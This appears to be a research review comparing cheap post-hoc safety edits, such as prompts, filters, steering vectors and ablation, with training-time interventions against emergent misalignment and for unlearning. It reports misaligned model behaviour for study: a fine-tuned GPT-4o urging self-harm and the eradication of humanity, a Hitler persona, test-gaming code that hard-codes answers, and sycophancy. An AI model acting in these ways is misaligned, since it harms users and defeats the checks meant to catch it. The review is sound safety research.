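# Cheap post-hoc edits as baselines for training-time safety interventions

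## What counts as a cheap edit, and why compare against one

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a word, and it repeats this step to write answers, essays and code. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers inside it. Developers set the weights by training. They run the model on examples, measure the error of its predictions with a formula called the loss, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The first and longest round of training uses a very large, general collection of text. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a smaller, more specific set of examples, and companies use it to give a general model a house style, a speciality or a habit of refusing dangerous requests.

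Fine-tuning can also make a model behave worse, sometimes in ways its developers did not foresee. They can address this during training or afterwards. A training-time safety intervention changes the data, the loss or the model's internal computation during training to try to make the model safer. A cheap post-hoc edit is a change made after training that takes few resources and no further full training run, such as adding an instruction to the start of every conversation or slightly adjusting the numbers inside the model. Training-time methods usually take more data, computing and access, so anyone who proposes one should be able to say whether a cheap edit would have been enough.

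### Weights, activations and directions

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as reliable on the target task, but says it needs a lot of data and computing and is prone to making a model forget skills it had. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way to train fewer parameters. The developer freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each weight matrix, where each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a correction of rank 32 means training about 262,000 parameters instead of almost 17 million. LoRA still requires training, with examples, a loss and repeated backward passes through the model to compute the updates.

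A model's weights stay the same from one request to the next, while its activations are intermediate numbers that it computes afresh for each input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every position in the text has a long list of these numbers that passes up through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so the list at any layer is the sum of the input's representation and the outputs of all the layers below. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this running sum the residual stream in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models. A researcher can also add something to the sum, and all the later layers will receive it as part of their input.

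A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, some concepts correspond to a single direction. How far the activations lie along that direction then approximates how strongly the concept is present, and pushing them along it changes the model's behaviour to match. Barez and colleagues find good support for this claim, but considerable evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis, which covers every concept. They also caution that a direction that turns refusal on and off may be only one of the ways the model represents refusal, or only part of how it does so. This caution matters for every edit of this kind.

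Finding a direction takes a subtraction. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, follow a recipe that Runjin Chen and colleagues published in 2025 under the name of persona vectors. Suppose the trait is "evil". The researchers instruct a language model to play an evil character and have it answer questions that invite evil answers. A second model acts as judge and discards answers that do not show the trait. They then build a matching pile of answers without the trait, run the model they want to edit over both piles, record its activations at each layer, and average over all the response tokens (the word-pieces of the answers) in each pile. The vector for a layer is

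v = (mean activation on trait answers) − (mean activation on anti-trait answers).

In *Selective Steering* (2026), Dang and Ngo compute the same difference of means on two sets of prompts, then divide the vector by its length to keep only the direction. Building a direction takes a modest amount of data and no weight updates. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), Raj built directions for seven behaviours using between 204 and 900 contrasting examples for each.

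The subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets of answers, including unwanted ones. If the evil answers are also shorter and ruder, the vector will point partly towards brevity and rudeness. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoids this by generating each answer once and running the identical text through the model twice, first after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and then after a description of the same speaker as carefully cautious. Because the text is the same both times, subtracting cancels its effect and leaves the effect of the description. Nadaf keeps a subspace, meaning a small set of directions, instead of a single direction.

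### The two families

| Family | Where it acts | Example | Access | Data | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-time | Data | Mixing safe examples into the training set | Control of the training run | Extra safe examples | A training run |
| Training-time | Loss | A penalty for drifting away from the original model | Control of the training run | Often none beyond the training set | A training run, plus the cost of the penalty |
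| Training-time | Forward pass | Adding or removing a direction while the model trains | Control of the run and of the activations | Contrasting prompts | A training run, plus extraction of the direction |
| Post-hoc | Prompt or filter | An instruction before the user's text, or a check on the answer | An ordinary programming interface | None, or a few test cases | Some extra text, or a second model call, per request |
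| Post-hoc | Activations: steering | Adding a fixed vector as the model writes | Activations of the running model | Some hundreds of contrasting examples | Extraction once; very little per request |
| Post-hoc | Activations: ablation | Removing what lies along a direction | Activations of the running model | As for steering | As for steering |
| Post-hoc | Weights | Changing matrices so that they cannot write along a direction | The weights themselves | As for steering | One calculation; nothing per request |

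Limited access to a model often rules out an edit before cost becomes relevant. A firm that rents a model over the internet can write prompts and filters, together called guardrails, but it usually cannot reach the activations. For those who can, editing activations adds negligible computation during use, according to Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*.

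The training-time rows differ a good deal from one another. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares penalties on the loss with mixtures of safe data. The penalties were very sensitive to their settings. Only the mixtures consistently let the model learn its narrow task as well as an undefended run did, and the best of them worked with as little as 5% added safety data.

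Some methods are hard to place in the table. Fine-tuning a finished model on safe examples happens after training, but it needs data, a loss and a training run, so it does not count as a cheap edit here. A method that starts from a direction and ends in training does not count either. Wehner and colleagues illustrate this kind of method with an honesty vector that guides the training of a LoRA module.

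Preventative steering uses the same vector as inference-time steering, but it is a training-time intervention because it only works for someone who controls the fine-tuning run. Inference-time steering subtracts the vector for an unwanted trait while a finished model generates text. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo et al., 2026) explains that preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning, so that the weights don't have to encode the trait, and removes it afterwards. Inoculation prompting applies the same idea with a prompt. The developer puts an instruction to misbehave in front of the training examples and removes it later.

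Some training-time changes also take almost no extra compute or effort. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tests one such change, stopping fine-tuning early. In five of the seven runs where insecure code had made a model broadly misaligned, an earlier checkpoint avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of the performance on the task. A training method that takes a lot of compute or effort may therefore have a much easier training-time alternative.

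### Why a baseline

Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes a model on contaminated data and finds that 30% of its answers are harmful, compared with 3% when it uses a new training method. This shows that the method has an effect, but not that it is worth using, because adding one sentence to the prompt might also have reduced the figure to 3%. To find out, the laboratory needs to test a third condition, the undefended model with this cheap edit applied. This is the baseline, the simpler method that the new one must beat to justify the extra effort.

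Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) made this argument about unlearning, the attempt to make a model behave as if it had never learned something, in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*. They found that simple guardrails, such as prompts and filters, gave results comparable to fine-tuning on three popular benchmarks. They advised trying the simplest approach before drawing conclusions about complicated ones, but did not conclude that guardrails solve unlearning. They also noted that the guardrails exposed weaknesses in the benchmarks.

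That second finding makes a match between the edit and the training method hard to interpret. The behaviour may be easy to change, in which case the training added nothing. Or the benchmark may look only at answers to ordinary questions, where a model that has lost a piece of knowledge looks the same as one prompted to hide it. Thaker and colleagues assumed users who reach the model only through an interface and do not try to trick it. A match is good enough for such users, but it shows very little about how either method would hold up against someone who has the weights and can delete the prompt.

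A post-hoc edit sometimes achieves only part of what a training-time intervention does. When Nadaf removed his subspace from the activations throughout a fine-tune, broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. When he removed it only at generation, from a model that was already misaligned, about 36% of the misalignment went away. The behaviour, once learned, may have other routes to expression, or removal at generation may just be a weaker operation. His measurements do not separate the two explanations. The training-time removal also does not look like a clean fix, because narrow-task adherence, a measure of how well the model still does the specific thing it was learning, fell from 0.902 to zero. Part of that drop follows from the arithmetic, since Nadaf computed adherence from the same alignment scores as the misalignment rate.

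An edit can also match the training method's trait score by making the model incoherent. When Tang and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, away from hallucination at inference, its coherence score fell to 40% at the highest steering strength. The score stayed above 89% in their other trials of inference-time steering. An incoherent model shows few bad traits, so anyone who looks only at the trait score will mistake this damage for success.

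If a well-implemented edit fails outright, the training has achieved something the edit could not. But if a vector fails because it was applied at the wrong layer or at too low a strength, that failure is not evidence for the value of training. The choice of strength, called the operating point, can tip the comparison in favor of either the edit or the training.

### Emergent misalignment as a test bed

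Many of these comparisons use emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Jan Betley and colleagues gave it that name in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. On questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for the eradication of humanity. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the code matters as well as the code itself. The set-up is convenient for testing safety methods because it is quick to produce and researchers can check whether the model can still do the narrow task when a method is applied.

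The usual score comes from a judge, a second language model that rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and, separately, for coherence. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta et al., 2026) describes the calculation as an average of the scores among the judge's 20 most probable next tokens, weighted by probability. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) gives its judges a coherence scale on which 0 is nonsense, 50 is partly meaningful but confused or rambling, and 100 is clear.

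The coherence threshold keeps incoherent answers from being counted as misaligned. But when researchers compute the misalignment rate over coherent answers only, as Domingues and colleagues do, a fix that ruins half of a model's output is judged only on the other half. The threshold can exclude many answers even when no fix is applied. In their tests, fine-tuning lowered the share of coherent answers from Qwen3-8B by 26.5 percentage points on average. A misalignment rate is therefore almost impossible to interpret without a coherence figure.

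Even with a baseline for comparison, the rate of misaligned answers is a rough measure. Betley and colleagues found 20% misaligned answers on eight questions they had selected and 6% on 48 they had registered in advance. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned models on two harmless datasets, one of aesthetic preferences and one of scatological ones, and the standard scoring still marked 5.88% and 4.52% of coherent answers as misaligned. These rates are close to what other researchers had reported for some explicitly malicious datasets. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that benign data can cause emergent misalignment. The result also means that a difference of a few points between two fixes is weak evidence for either. Models with the same overall rate can also differ in specific behaviours. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, Domingues and colleagues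 found that 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one of eight behaviours, most often deception, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible shift.

The choice of model matters as much. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that all four model families it tested, including open models of 235 and 397 billion weights, became misaligned after the same kind of training. Training on reckless medical advice induces misalignment more strongly than training on insecure code, and it affected all twelve models Schreiber and Goldstein tried. If a model barely becomes misaligned, every fix will look perfect, and a cheap edit will match a training-time intervention because there is little to fix.

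Researchers need a separate check that a fix has not made the model less capable. The most common is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test of broad academic knowledge. Raj accepts a steering strength only if accuracy on MMLU and two similar tests falls by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. However, neither MMLU nor coherence measures safety. When Tang and colleagues applied preventative steering against hallucination to Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU stayed between 69.6% and 70.3% at every strength, and coherence hardly moved. Over the same range, the success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. This was an improvement, but MMLU and coherence could just as easily have stayed steady while safety got worse.

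## How often the comparison is made

Researchers who propose a post-hoc edit can test it against fine-tuning, and those who propose a new training method can test it against an edit. The only systematic count of these comparisons covers papers about edits. It comes from Wehner and colleagues' survey of representation engineering, a family of methods that locate a concept inside a model and then change the activations or weights to control behaviour. These methods include steering, ablation and weight projection.

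### Papers that propose an edit

Wehner and colleagues drew on more than 130 papers. They searched exhaustively up to the end of August 2024 and added many later papers without promising full coverage. They looked for experiments that compared an edit with prompting, fine-tuning, or decoding-based methods, which change next-token probabilities during generation without altering the model's internals. For each comparison, they recorded which method controlled the behaviour better and, where the data allowed, which preserved more of the model's general capability. They averaged results across tasks when a paper had several, and they used the strongest baseline when it had several of the same kind.

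By the survey's count, 25 of 130 papers on editing representations (about 19%) compared an edit with fine-tuning, 24 (18%) with prompting and 7 (5%) with decoding-based methods. These groups overlap: the survey's appendix lists 36 different papers under prompting or fine-tuning, eight of them under both. The prompting list is incomplete, with 19 distinct entries against the 24 in the text, so the number of papers that made at least one of these two comparisons is probably between 36 and 41, or 28% to 32% of the total. Roughly seven in ten papers made neither.

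Where researchers did make the comparison, the edit usually won:

| Edit compared with | Edit controls better | Equal | Edit controls worse | Edit keeps more capability | Equal | Edit keeps less capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 18 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning | 18 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Decoding-based methods | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the survey's table, the results for control add up to 25 comparisons with prompting and 26 with fine-tuning, one more in each case than the text gives. The percentages in the text are based on the smaller totals and show the edit doing better in 75% of comparisons with prompting and 72% of those with fine-tuning. Using the table's totals lowers these figures only slightly, to 72% and 69%.

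The gaps in the capability columns matter more. Researchers compared capability in only 7 of the 25 prompting cases and 11 of the 26 fine-tuning cases. In the other 15 fine-tuning cases, the edit may have achieved better control by damaging the model, and the count would not show this. The wider literature has the same gap, as Wehner and colleagues found that only 35% of papers report how an edit changed the model's capabilities.

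They also warn that most of the comparisons come from papers about edits, which biases the results in favour of edits. Of the 87 papers they counted from before September 2024, 60 set out mainly to improve a method, 22 to apply one, and only 3 to evaluate existing methods. Papers that propose a method rarely report the concepts it failed to control, while more neutral investigations often find some. So the edits' 18 wins and 5 losses against fine-tuning come mostly from comparisons in which the people who developed the edit also chose the task, the competing method and the settings. The edit won every comparison that used fewer than 500 examples, but fine-tuning on so little data may be a weak baseline.

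The survey also divides edits from training in a way that doesn't suit this comparison. It counts ReFT, which learns adapters for a model's internal representations, and BiPO, which trains a steering vector with a loss based on human preferences, as edits, although both require optimisation that plain steering does not. Its fine-tuning list includes the method of Yu and colleagues, which removes the refusal direction during safety training so that the model has to learn a more robust way of refusing. That method is a training-time intervention, so its success is not evidence for post-hoc edits.

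Many of the papers have little to do with safety. Lucchetti and Guha steer a model so that irrelevant changes to program code are less likely to disrupt its predictions of data types. Guo and colleagues try to improve a cross-language search system. Results on safety topics are mixed. The survey cites four papers in which edits prevented harmful output better than prompts or fine-tuning did. For truthfulness, edits often did better than fine-tuning but sometimes did worse than a prompt.

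Even without bias, this count would not quite measure how often edits are compared with training-time safety interventions. In most of these experiments, fine-tuning is another way to teach the model the behaviour that the edit is meant to produce. A training-time safety intervention is usually meant to let a model learn something useful from a dataset without also picking up something bad. The survey's comparisons rarely test whether an edit could achieve that on an undefended model.

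### Papers that propose a training method

Nobody appears to have made a matching count of papers on training-time safety. Six papers from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of current practice, and two of them include a post-hoc baseline.

One comparison is in *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned small open models on data that teaches a useful skill together with a bad habit. In one of their four settings, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from Python solutions that pass the one visible test by hard-coding its answer and fail on other inputs. During training, the inoculation prompt asked for this kind of code. For the baseline, the researchers left the training prompts unchanged and added a safety instruction at test time, such as a request for a general solution. Lyu and colleagues had proposed this method in 2024 under the name "Pure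 Tuning, Safe Testing".

The design has two strengths. The researchers could add the same safety instruction to the inoculated model, which separates the effect of the training prompt from that of the test prompt. They also tried seven test-time instructions in the sycophancy setting, where a model learns to agree with users who are wrong, and reported the best one as the baseline. They concluded that inoculation worked better than the test-time instruction.

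The other baseline is a steering vector. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, try to prevent emergent misalignment by stopping a model from strengthening certain internal features. They find the features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The procedure starts with an ordinary fine-tune on bad financial advice, which produces a misaligned copy of the model. The researchers run the original and the copy on 44 prompts and look for features whose average activation has changed most. They then test these candidates by steering. A good candidate makes the original model misbehave when they push its activations one way, and repairs the misaligned copy when they push them the other way. They keep 20 features and fine-tune the original model again, with an extra term in the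 loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is a feature's activation in the model being trained, and z₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original. The sum is over the selected features and is averaged over the tokens of the answer. The formula is for features that rise with misalignment, and z and z₀ are swapped for features that fall with it. The penalty is zero unless training moves a feature in the harmful direction, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

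For their post-hoc baseline, Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned the model normally and then steered it. They built steering vectors from the sparse autoencoder and from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, and reported whichever worked better. They also tested three other training-time methods: inoculation prompting, preventative steering and a penalty for drifting from the original model. They compared the methods at a range of strengths and averaged the results over six kinds of training data. By their measures, their method gave the best trade-off.

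Those measures affect how a post-hoc edit scores. One is the reduction in misaligned answers to general questions. The other is adherence to the narrow task, which is to give bad advice. A model therefore gets full marks if it keeps recommending ruinous investments but behaves well on every other subject. Ustaomeroglu and Qu deliberately chose this as a severe test, since the two goals conflict. But a steering vector loses points if it also restores sound financial advice, which a firm that had accidentally fine-tuned on contaminated data would count as a benefit.

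The other four papers compare training methods with one another or with no protection. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* tests the widest range of methods, including penalties, data mixtures, preventative steering and inoculation prompting, but it does not test any edit to the finished model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, developed the same technique as Wichers and colleagues at the same time. They compared inoculated models with unprotected ones and tried different wordings of the training prompt. They also varied the system prompt (the standing instruction that comes before a conversation) at test time, to see whether the unwanted behaviour would come back in inoculated models. They did not report giving the unprotected models a protective prompt as a rival method.

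Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied inoculation prompting, mixing safe data into the training set, and fine-tuning on safe data afterwards. They call the last of these "post-hoc", but it is a second training run on up to 10,000 conversations. One experiment came close to a prompt baseline. They trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that leads it to adopt a Hitler persona when a question has a particular format. They then tested the models trained without inoculation under the same system prompts as the inoculated ones, including generic instructions to be helpful. Some prompts made the persona more frequent and others less, with no clear pattern. However, they were looking for triggers and did not search for the prompt that protected best.

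kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, remove directions from the activations while a model trains. One way they find these directions is to fine-tune a model without protection and apply principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to the difference between its activations and those of the original. This picks out the directions along which the two models differ most. The researchers then read texts that score high and low on each direction, select those that seem to represent concepts such as violence or illegal activity, and train again with these directions projected out. They checked their method against training on fewer examples and against removing random directions. Their summary of the work mentions no test in which they removed the chosen directions from the finished model.

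| Paper | Training-time intervention | Post-hoc baseline | On the same fine-tuned model? | Measured besides the unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wichers and colleagues | Inoculation prompting | Prompt | Yes | Skill at the task in each setting; instruction following |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Penalty on selected features | Steering | Yes | Narrow task, coherence, refusals |
| *In-Training Defenses* | Penalties, preventative steering, inoculation, safe data | None | Not applicable | Narrow task, coherence, three harmless tasks |
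| Tan and colleagues | Inoculation prompting | None | Not applicable | Narrow task, instruction following |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Safe data during or after the harmful data; inoculation | None | Not applicable | Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness |
| kh4dien and colleagues | Ablation during fine-tuning | None in the summary | Not applicable | Narrow task |

Two of the six papers ran a post-hoc baseline in their main experiments, one using a prompt and the other steering. Both applied it to a model after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, which is the right condition. None of the six reports an output filter, an ablation of the finished model or a weight edit as a baseline. All six measured something besides the unwanted behaviour, although skill at a narrow task is not the same as general capability.

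Six hand-picked papers can't establish how often the field makes this comparison, and the tally changes easily with the choice of papers. Nadaf, and Tang and colleagues, each intervened both during fine-tuning and at generation, and including their two papers would make the tally four out of eight. The sample also leans heavily towards work on emergent misalignment. Researchers who filter pretraining data or work on reinforcement learning may make the comparison more or less often.

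### Why researchers leave it out

The effort required explains very little about how often the comparison is made. A prompt baseline takes one sentence and a second round of testing. Some training methods also already produce everything a post-hoc edit needs. Ustaomeroglu and Qu have to steer a misaligned model back towards good behaviour before they can choose which features to penalise. kh4dien and colleagues start from an unprotected fine-tuned model and a set of directions to remove, so they could remove those directions from that model directly.

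In some cases, limited access to the model better explains why the comparison is missing. Tan et al. and Dubiński et al. did much of their work on GPT models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's API, so they could not use steering or ablation. They could still have tested a protective prompt, and both groups repeated some experiments on open models, where steering was also possible.

Whether a paper makes the comparison seems to depend more on which methods it treats as competitors than on which research community it comes from. Some researchers study the inside of finished models and others study training, but the two groups overlap. Daniel Tan of University College London co-wrote the survey that counted these comparisons and two of the four papers without a post-hoc baseline. Samuel Marks worked on inoculation prompting with Wichers and on concept ablation fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues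 recommend inoculation prompting because, unlike the alternatives they consider, it needs no additional data, no change to the training objective and no access to the model's internals. Those are real advantages over other training methods, but an instruction added at test time has all three and also leaves the training data untouched.

A more principled reason for omitting the comparison is a difference in threat models, meaning assumptions about who might cause harm and what they can do. *In-Training Defenses* is about companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an interface. A customer may upload a narrow, harmless-looking dataset, by accident or on purpose, and get back a broadly misaligned model. The paper accepts that steering can reverse the misalignment during use, but treats steering as out of scope because it does not prevent such a model from being created.

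The strength of this reason depends on the threat. An edit applied when the model is used comes too late if the model can take harmful actions during training, and it is missing if someone steals the weights. But a customer who fine-tunes a model through an interface normally also uses it through one. The company runs every request on its own machines and could steer every answer, so the customer would only use the edited model. Steering is then a direct alternative to the training-time defences, and excluding it leaves open whether the company needs them.

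Dubiński and colleagues leave out preventative steering and penalties for drift because companies do not commonly use them to train their models. That is a sensible way to choose which training methods to examine. The same rule would include prompts if it were applied to post-hoc methods, since Wehner and colleagues describe prompting as the most commonly used way to steer a model's behaviour.

The lack of a shared benchmark makes the problem worse, because researchers can't look up how well a post-hoc edit would have done. Wehner and colleagues found no benchmark that tests edits comprehensively. Even AxBench, which covers 500 concepts, is limited to concepts of a similar type. Papers on emergent misalignment often use the same eight questions, but their models, training data and judges differ. *In-Training Defenses* measured 4.01% misaligned answers from a Qwen model with 7 billion weights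 after fine-tuning it on insecure code without a defense. Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured 40% from a Llama model of similar size after fine-tuning on bad financial advice, using different questions and judges. A 90% reduction would be a fall of about 3.6 percentage points in the first case and 36 in the second.

The discussion in *In-Training Defenses* compares a reduction of about 95%, for preventative steering and the penalty for drift, with the roughly 85% that Wang and colleagues reported for steering a finished model. But Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o, while the training-time results come from much smaller Qwen models. The paper's own figures for the 7-billion-weight model also put the reduction from the penalty nearer 91.5%, averaged over four datasets. A gap of this size between different models is poor evidence that training-time defenses work better than steering. The researchers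 could easily have tested this directly by subtracting an "evil" vector while the unprotected misaligned models generated their answers. They already had those models, and had computed the vector for preventative steering in less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

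## Prompts and filters against fine-tuning

Research on unlearning and honesty shows how guardrails compare with fine-tuning. Unlearning research tries to stop a model from giving out certain knowledge, while honesty research tries to stop it from hiding what it knows.

### How a guardrail works

A prompt prefix is an instruction that the operator of a service writes once and the service's software adds to the start of every request. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the instruction and the request together, but nothing forces the answer to comply. The prefix works only as far as earlier training taught the model to follow instructions, so the same prefix can fail on a weak model and succeed on a strong one. It is also added to requests that have nothing to do with the forbidden topic.

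An input filter checks the request before the main model receives it. The check can be a list of words, a small classifier, or a language model that answers yes or no to a question about the request. If the request passes, the main model answers it as usual. If it fails, the software returns a fixed refusal or changes the request, for instance by adding a prefix.

An output filter runs the same kind of check on the finished answer and replaces it with a refusal if it fails. This costs more, because the model has to write an answer that the user may never see. In return, it can catch a forbidden fact that slips out in reply to an innocent-looking question. (Developers also speak of filtering when they remove documents from the pretraining data, but that is a training-time intervention.)

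A test of a filter has to report both how often it lets forbidden questions through and how often it blocks permitted ones. If the test reported only the first, a filter that blocks every question would get a perfect score.

### Three tests of forgetting

In 2024, Thaker and colleagues tested guardrails as a baseline for unlearning on three benchmarks that other researchers had built with fine-tuning in mind. Most of the models were versions of Llama 2, which is now old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. The weaknesses they exposed in the benchmarks still matter.

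**Who's Harry Potter.** Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich published this test in 2023, along with a method for making Llama-2-7B, a small open model, forget the Harry Potter novels. They compile a dictionary that pairs words from the books with neutral replacements, and train a second model to predict the books' text better than the original does. They use both to estimate what a model never trained on the books would predict, then fine-tune the original towards those predictions. To score the result, they have GPT-4 rate the model's answers to 300 questions about the books on a scale from 0 to 5 for familiarity with the story.

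Thaker and colleagues replaced fine-tuning with a two-sentence prefix that told the model to answer as if it had never known the Harry Potter books, and not to reveal that it had unlearned anything. The prefix halved the familiarity score of Llama-2-7B, but 20 steps of fine-tuning reduced it further. With the same prefix, Llama-2-13B scored lower than the fine-tuned 7B model, and GPT-4 scored lower than every Llama model, including the fine-tuned ones. These last two results compare different models, though, and fine-tuning worked better on Llama-2-7B, the only model that had both treatments.

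In some of its failures, the small model complied only superficially. When asked for the name of a potion that lets the drinker take on another person's appearance, it began its answer by denying any knowledge of such a potion and then named Polyjuice Potion.

The prefix also greatly reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which a model picks the most sensible of four endings for a short description. Accuracy fell from 0.577 to 0.189, compared with 0.557 after 120 steps of fine-tuning and about 0.25 for random guessing. Since the weights had not changed, the model cannot have lost any common sense, and the prefix must have disturbed how it ranked the endings. Accuracy on an easy set of school science questions also fell, from 0.744 to 0.639, while accuracy on two other tests hardly changed. An operator could avoid most of this damage by adding the prefix only when an input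 filter flags the question.

**TOFU** is a benchmark of 4,000 question-answer pairs about fictional authors. Its developers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on all of them, then asked other researchers to make the model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the material (2, 10 or 20 authors). Because the authors are fictional, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else.

Adding a prefix did not change the answers here, probably because the model had memorised most of them word for word. Thaker and colleagues then tried four filters. One searched for the authors' names. Two used a language model, either GPT-4 or an untuned Llama-2-7B, to judge whether the text contained information about any of the listed people. The fourth was a small classifier trained on the TOFU data on top of a frozen Llama-2-7B.

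| Filter | 1%: refused / kept | 5%: refused / kept | 10%: refused / kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 100% / 100% | 94% / 100% | 92% / 100% |
| GPT-4 | 95% / 99.8% | 97.5% / 99.6% | 92.2% / 99.5% |
| Llama-2-7B with trained classifier | 97% / 99% | 99% / 99% | 97% / 93% |
| Llama-2-7B, untuned | 82.5% / 75.3% | 99.5% / 9.9% | 92.5% / 21.2% |

"Refused" is the share of questions about the forgotten authors that the system declined to answer, and "kept" is the share of other questions that it still answered correctly. The bottom row shows why both measures are necessary. At the 5% setting, the untuned Llama filter refused 99.5% of the questions it should have refused, more than GPT-4 did, but it did so by blocking almost everything. Only 9.9% of the permitted questions still got a correct answer. The number of names on the list may explain why the filter blocked so much, but it did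 slightly better with 20 authors than with 10, so the particular names may matter too.

Keyword search did so well because nearly every TOFU question contains the name of exactly one author. In real use, people can ask about someone without naming them, and a list of names would miss those questions. The result therefore reflects how TOFU's questions are written more than how well keyword filters work in general.

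The keyword filter also broke one of TOFU's own measures, the truth ratio:

truth ratio = (average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length)) ÷ P(correct answer | question)^(1/length)

Here P is the probability the model gives to an answer, and the exponent stops long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. The average is over several altered, incorrect versions of the answer, and the denominator uses a paraphrase of the correct answer. A higher ratio means the model favours the correct answer less, which is the goal for forgotten authors. But most of the paraphrased correct answers contain the author's name. A system with the keyword filter can never produce them, so their probability is zero and the ratio is undefined. Thaker and colleagues recommend running a keyword filter as a quick check on any new benchmark or measure.

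The **Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP)** is a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They are a proxy for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or launch a cyberattack. A successful method lowers accuracy on these questions and preserves accuracy on MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge.

The prefix for this benchmark read "If the query can be used to create a weapon, answer incorrectly." An output filter could not help because the model answers with a single letter, which does not show whether the question was about nerve agents or cell division. Thaker and colleagues therefore filtered the questions instead. They asked Llama-2-7B whether each question involved topics such as biology or computer science and, if so, whether it would be appropriate for a general college exam. If a question was on topic but not appropriate,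 they passed it to the main model with an instruction to give a random incorrect answer.

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 40.7 |
| Prompt prefix | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 46.1 |
| Input filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 56.6 |
| Trained classifier | 31.7 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 54.1 |

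The figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give about 25. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) is the fine-tuning method that came with the benchmark. SSD (selective synaptic dampening) weakens chosen weights without retraining. RMU was far better than the prefix or the simple filter on biology and cybersecurity, but had no effect on chemistry. It also lowered accuracy on MMLU's virology questions, a neighbouring subject it was supposed to leave alone, from 52.4% to 25.9%, while the filter lowered it to 48.2%.

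Calling the guardrails "comparable" to fine-tuning overstates how well they did on these numbers, except for the trained classifier. When Thaker and colleagues trained the classifier on WMDP's corpus of scientific articles, it did no better than chance on the benchmark questions. They then trained it on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, which produced the row above. This gave it an advantage over RMU, which was trained only on the articles.

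The simple filter checks whether a question belongs in a college exam, so it separates expert questions from ordinary ones rather than dangerous questions from safe ones. The two divisions nearly coincide on this benchmark, but in real use, a virologist with a legitimate advanced question would get a deliberately wrong answer.

Multiple-choice accuracy also doesn't show whether a model lacks the answer or knows it and picks another letter. A model that followed the instruction to answer incorrectly every time would score zero, which would count as the best possible forgetting on the benchmark. But the model has to know the right answer to avoid it every time, and a user could find that answer by asking repeatedly and eliminating the letters the model picks.

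### Knowledge that stays in the weights

The main objection is that a guardrail removes nothing from the model. The strict definition of unlearning requires weights that look as if developers had retrained the model from scratch without the data. No prompt or filter can meet that definition, and the filters would also fail TOFU's statistical test, which compares a model's outputs with those of a retrained one.

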